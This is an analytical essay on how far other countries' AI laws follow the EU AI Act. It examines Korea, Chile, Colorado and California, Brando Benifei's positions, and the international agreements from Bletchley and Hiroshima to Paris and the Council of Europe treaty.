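The EU and Korean laws both have extra rules for the most powerful models, which they identify partly by how many calculations went into training them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure as Korea. This does not prove that Korea borrowed the figure, but it suggests that Korean officials were looking at American rules as well as the EU's.

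Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The tiers resemble the EU's, but as with Korea, the resemblance alone doesn't show where they came from. Japan's AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and has no risk tiers or fines. Almada notes that people sometimes attribute even the Japanese and Korean laws to EU influence, but for Japan this is true only if any national law about AI counts as a copy.

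### Canada and the American states

Canada once seemed to be following the EU more closely than any other large economy, but its bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, would have put duties on "high-impact" systems. CEPA named Canada and Brazil as the only two countries drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, and described the Canadian bill as still uncertain, though it had already lapsed.

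In the United States, Colorado came closest to the European model. Its 2024 law requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Almada reports that American lawyers described the law as influenced by the EU's approach, and its vocabulary supports that description. Colorado adopted its law shortly before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, but the European proposal had been public for three years. The Colorado legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

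Later state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, instead regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's September 2025 law requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which came out two months earlier. But California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on the same subject in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. None of the three states' laws sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, so they don't closely match the framework Benifei had in mind.

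### Why there are so few copies

The AI Act offers foreign governments no reward like the GDPR's adequacy decisions. The nearest thing is Article 39, which lets independent bodies in another country test and certify AI systems for the European market if the EU has signed an agreement with that country. A Korean manufacturer, for example, might get its certificate in Seoul. The testing body has to meet the EU's requirements, but the country's own AI law is not considered, so a government could sign such an agreement without passing one. The benefit is also small, because most makers of high-risk systems do not need a testing body.

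Copying the AI Act is also hard for a country without Europe's institutions. The Act grew out of decades of EU product-safety law, and it relies on standards organisations, testing bodies and national inspectors that already existed. Almada thinks many countries lack the legal and technical expertise to apply the Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, even if they want to. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects similar criticisms from scholars of poorer countries, who worry about weak enforcement and a poor fit with local economies and social norms. Peru may face these problems.

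Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, blames the law's complexity. CEPA reports that he describes a "patchwork effect", because the Act combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute of 113 articles and thirteen annexes. I do not think this explains very much by itself, since the same could be said of any long law. The GDPR has 99 articles and spread anyway, and Chile's drafters took the risk tiers and the bans and left out most of the rest. Complexity seems to better explain why countries simplify the Act than why they ignore it.

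Governments' desire for an AI industry best explains these cases. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok attributes the Brussels effect's success with online services largely to the size of the European market and the EU's ability to agree on one set of rules for all its members. With AI, countries want their own language models and successful start-ups, and the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. Korea paired its law with tax breaks and research funds. Chile helped launch Latam-GPT, a model trained on Latin American data, and its new government objects to the European approach because it wants investment. There is also some pressure from the United States, where President Trump signed a memorandum in February 2025 against foreign rules that he considers unfair to American companies.

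### Whether copying would spread European values

Almada and his colleague Anca Radu have argued that if more countries copied the Act, this could work against the values the EU hopes to promote. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product-safety law, under its power to regulate the single market. Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty brake, but much less well for welfare software that treats many thousands of people slightly unfairly, because no single decision looks serious. The Act also leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which private bodies write with little public involvement. A country that copies the Act takes on the weaknesses of a law designed around the EU's limited powers, even though its own parliament could probably have legislated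 on rights directly.

The same gap also weakens the Brussels effect, because a company that complies with the AI Act may still break the law in a country with stronger rights.

Legislators' choices so far only modestly support this worry. Brazil's senators borrowed the framework and strengthened the rights in it. Korea dropped the bans, which weakens protection, but its law encourages companies to assess how high-impact systems affect fundamental rights. Almada and Radu thought the danger was greater among companies and the public, who may take a European certificate as proof that a system respects people's rights. The Act also gained some direct protections during the negotiations, including the right to an explanation that Benifei celebrated in 2024. A flawed copy does harm only if it is adopted instead of something better. In Chile, the alternative in 2026 was a more flexible law, which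 showed no sign of protecting rights more strongly.

### More time, or a looser standard

Few countries have followed the Act so far. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation*, Commission official Kilian Gross called it a "pretty compelling" example for other jurisdictions, even if they might take some time to follow, and praised the EU for staying consistent amid political volatility. The history of the GDPR partly supports him, since it built on a European directive of 1995 that other countries had been imitating for two decades. CEPA also allows that a scandal or a fatal accident could lead governments to look for a ready-made law, and Europe's would be available.

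But the remark about consistency is less convincing now that the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. The AI Act's influence can also fade with time. Chile's bill was closest to the EU's approach in 2023, before the Act became law, and the delay since then has given a less sympathetic government the chance to rewrite it.

Benifei has a looser standard than the Commission for whether a country has followed the AI Act. He would accept "less mandatory" laws, as Reuters reported in 2023, so Korea's counts as a success for him because it has a high-impact category, even though its fines are tiny. The looser standard makes his claim more accurate, because legislatures that take an interest in the Act do tend to keep some version of its tiers and soften the penalties. It still excludes some laws, including Japan's, which has no tiers, and California's.

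The more of the AI Act a country leaves out, the harder it is to credit Europe, because less remains that could only have come from the Act. Eventually all that is left is the principle that riskier uses deserve stricter rules, which Korean legislators could have found in the OECD's work or in their own country's product-safety law. Chile's drafters named the AI Act as their source, but a looser standard for what counts as copying does not help Benifei there, because the Chilean bill was already a close copy and has not passed.

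## Benifei and the international agreements on AI

Benifei asked for international talks on AI before the EU had finished its own law. In April 2023, he and eleven colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, and most of their requests fell outside the AI Act.

### From the April 2023 letter to Bletchley Park

The main request from the members of the European Parliament was for European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and then-US President Joe Biden to convene a summit to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying "very powerful" AI. They proposed that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU-US talks, settle the agenda at its next meeting. They also wanted the European Parliament and Congress involved, because legislatures would have to turn the principles into law. They asked democratic countries to think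 about systems of oversight, other countries to show restraint, and companies to keep control of what they were building.

They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and accepted what they took to be its core message, that AI needed much more political attention, but they rejected some of its "more alarmist statements". They took note of the proposed pause without supporting it. This caution probably made it easier to collect signatures from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

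A summit took place that year, on 1 and 2 November, at Bletchley Park in England. Britain convened it, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and there is no evidence that it did so because of the letter. Von der Leyen attended, and Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and representatives from China also attended, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

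The British hosts wanted to identify next steps for the safety of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, which was close to the subject Benifei and his colleagues had in mind. In the resulting Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that they need to work together on the safety of frontier models. The declaration was a political statement with no legal force, so it fell short of what the twelve members had wanted, which was principles that legislatures could write into law. Von der Leyen also seemed to want governments to move faster. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), the prepared text of her speech, she hoped that over the next five years they would "learn from the past, and act fast".

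Benifei does not appear to have said publicly whether Bletchley met the letter's requests. In 2024 he listed it among the places where governments were working on the dangers of AI.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, was working on AI at the same time. Its Hiroshima process, begun in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code includes pledges to be transparent and to reduce risks, for example by watermarking AI-generated media.

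In New York in November 2023, the month after the G7 agreed on the code, Benifei compared voluntary commitments with the EU's binding law, Reuters reported. His comparison therefore applied to the code as well as to the pledges of American companies. He objected that nobody could enforce such commitments, but he didn't dismiss them.

By the spring of 2024 Italy held the G7 presidency, and the group's digital ministers had promised to look for ways to monitor whether companies followed the code. Benifei told Publyon he hoped the G7's work would be meaningful "and not just a space for empty promises". Some of his doubt was probably about the Italian government rather than the Hiroshima process. He belongs to the opposition in Italy, and the interviewer had asked about the government's ambitions. He went on to complain that the government had offered "only promises" on AI at home, such as tax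 incentives that had not appeared.

In the same interview he gave his fullest account of what international agreements are for. He described transparency, data sharing and data security as global problems, and thought that different organisations should work on the parts that suited their strengths. He named the OECD, the United Nations, Bletchley and the G7, whose work he expected to carry over into the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. He said these efforts would eventually have to align to produce rules for matters that "cannot be dealt with via domestic legislation alone". He took a more modest view of the AI Act here than in Washington the following year, because he conceded that some problems are beyond the reach of any European law.

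### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 showed how hard such an alignment would be to achieve. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised, without taking on any legal duties, to make AI safe, transparent and trustworthy, to widen access to it, and to protect human rights and intellectual property.

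China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, and denied that Britain was following Washington's lead (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*).

The American vice president, JD Vance, was blunter. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that he also objected to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over its rules on removing content and misinformation. Weakening the AI Act alone would therefore not have met all his objections. Von der Leyen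 replied that AI needs people's confidence and has to be safe, but she also promised to cut red tape.

No public response from Benifei to Vance's speech or to the two refusals has come to light. In Washington that September, he named the United States and China among the powers that "together" set global standards with Europe, though he had little reason to think so after the Paris summit. In April 2023, he and his colleagues had expected democracies to agree on a common system of governance while other countries showed restraint. Less than two years later, China accepted a common text that the American government would not sign.

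### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first legally binding AI agreement. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Preparatory work began in 2019. In August 2022, the European Commission asked for authority to negotiate for the EU, so European officials were working on the treaty and the AI Act at the same time.

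The hardest dispute was about private companies. The United States and some other governments proposed to exempt companies automatically and let each country decide whether to include them. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the Commission opposed this because it thought the exemption would weaken the protection of human rights and conflict with international law. The Commission also wanted the treaty to fit the AI Act. It was wary of provisions that went further unless they strengthened human rights, though it supported extra protection for whistleblowers.

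Under the treaty, governments must at least address the risks and impacts of what companies do with AI, and can demand more from companies if they wish, according to Mario Hernández Ramos in EuroDIG's *Working Together for a Human-Centred Digital Future* (2025), the record of a conference on internet governance. By May 2025, Hernández Ramos chaired the committee that had drafted the treaty. Each government declares whether it will apply the treaty's full principles to companies or address the risks through other appropriate measures. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported that the assembly approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors.

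Suppose a welfare office uses AI to refuse someone's claim. Under the treaty, the state must make sure the claimant can get enough information to challenge the decision and has somewhere to complain. If a private bank uses AI to refuse the same person a loan, the protection depends on how the government has chosen to cover companies. The AI Act treats both uses as high-risk, and once the postponed duties apply, the makers of both systems will have to meet the same requirements.

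The treaty is also much less detailed than the Act. Hernández Ramos explained that the negotiators came from countries with very different legal systems, including the United States, Japan, Argentina and Israel, and that every added detail would have made agreement harder. They settled on general principles such as human dignity, transparency and accountability. Governments must provide for assessments of AI's effects on human rights and allow authorities to ban particular uses, but the treaty contains no list of bans like the EU's. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) points out that the treaty also does not explicitly require human oversight. The treaty places its duties on governments, so a company that breached the principles would answer to national law.

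The European Parliament's rapporteurs for the treaty, José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, wrote that recommendation. They called the treaty an "international baseline" and said that EU law already provides more protection. They also wanted the other signatories to "globalise this standard" and move closer to the EU's approach. However, a country can follow the treaty without adopting the AI Act's risk tiers or product checks, so ratification would spread some of the principles behind the Act but not most of its rules.

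Cepeda and Cunha note that the drafters took account of the OECD's principles and the G7's code. Voluntary texts therefore informed a binding one, which is close to what Benifei had hoped for when he told Publyon that the various efforts should align. He didn't mention the Council of Europe in that interview, although its negotiators were finishing the treaty around then.

### Parliament's vote and the wait for ratifications

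Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Benifei voted in favour, according to the official roll call (European Parliament, 2026). This is his only known act on the treaty. It reveals little about his views, because HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that all 116 Socialists and Democrats who took part voted the same way. He was not among the committee members who approved the recommendation in January, by 77 votes to 19 with 8 abstentions, and no speech by him on the treaty has surfaced.

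A large majority voted for the treaty, but the roll call shows that support for international rules on AI no longer extended as far to the right as it had in the April 2023 letter. Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, who had all signed the letter, voted for the treaty, as did Benifei. Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists, who had also signed it, abstained, along with most of his group. The parties to their right mostly voted against.

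The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 by the Council of Europe's count. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The EU also signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the three will probably have to come from European countries outside the EU, such as Iceland or Albania.

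After Albania signed, the treaty still needed ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives the date of the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force.

The United States and Britain had both signed the treaty before they turned down the Paris statement. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. Britain's refusal in Paris therefore did not mean it opposed every international agreement on AI. The United States signed under Biden, and that signature does not oblige the Trump administration to seek ratification.

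### The 2026 proposal for a safety body

According to issue 112 of *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (October 2026), Finland and Norway have since started an initiative for an international AI safety body, which the EU backs. The United States opposes it. Benifei does not appear to have taken a public position on it, although in 2023 he and his colleagues asked democratic countries to consider common systems of oversight.

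The AI Act may not cover models that a company is still testing. An international body could in principle examine these models before their release if governments gave it access to laboratories. But many of the most important laboratories are American, and the body would have trouble getting into them if the US government rejected it.

Benifei works with the United States mainly through Congress. He also coordinates his group's work in the Parliament's trade committee, according to the Delphi Forum's *Brando Benifei*. His offer in November 2026 to relaunch dialogue with the newly elected Congress is consistent with the 2023 letter, which treated American legislators as essential to any agreement. Members of Congress could write similar rules into American law or press the administration to change its policy, but they cannot themselves negotiate the country's entry into an international body.

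### Setting rules alone or learning from others

The Brussels effect needs no diplomacy, because companies carry the EU's rules abroad. Crum compares this with "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin about governments that face the same problem and do not know which solution will work, where no one can set the rules for everybody. The governments share some broad goals, try different methods, watch one another's results and copy what suits them. Their laws may become more alike, or stay different where their circumstances differ. Crum sees the two theories as points on a spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the extreme where the whole world recognises the EU as the rule-setter.

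Crum points to the Paris statement, whose signatories shared many of the concerns behind the AI Act but didn't cite it as a major inspiration. The cooperative theory would predict this, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory, because a short text that needed China's agreement was unlikely to credit a European law.

Crum's argument from the Act itself is better. The EU used one method for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, and another for general-purpose models, which it put under the central AI Office. It also left much of the detail to technical standards and codes of practice, whose drafters draw on experience outside Europe. Crum concludes that the EU is still learning how to regulate AI and has left itself room to change its approach, which makes the Act hard for others to copy in full.

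Benifei's remarks on diplomacy mostly favour international cooperation. In 2024 he described several organisations dividing up the work, with the EU as one participant. The signatories of the April 2023 letter went further, imagining that governments would agree on principles and that the European Parliament and Congress would both then write them into law. However, when he claimed in Washington that access to the European market regulates developers "everywhere in the world", he was describing the EU acting alone.

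Crum expects foreign rules to influence the EU as much as the EU influences others. Benifei departs from Crum's model on this point, because he often talks about what other countries could take from Europe but does not seem to have named a foreign rule that Europe should adopt. Like Benifei, the Commission was willing to cooperate but started from the AI Act, and in the treaty talks it tried to keep the text close to that law.

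American opposition is a bigger problem for the cooperative approach than for the Brussels effect. The AI Office can send questions to OpenAI without the American government's consent, although it may face trade retaliation. A common framework of the kind Benifei described in 2024 would be much less useful without the country where many leading developers are based. This may be partly why he relied on market access when he spoke in Washington in 2025.

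Neither the treaty nor the AI Act covers AI in weapons, which Benifei gives as an example of a danger that calls for a "common alphabet". The treaty's negotiators excluded national security from its scope with relatively little argument, so governments that wanted limits on such weapons would have to negotiate them separately.
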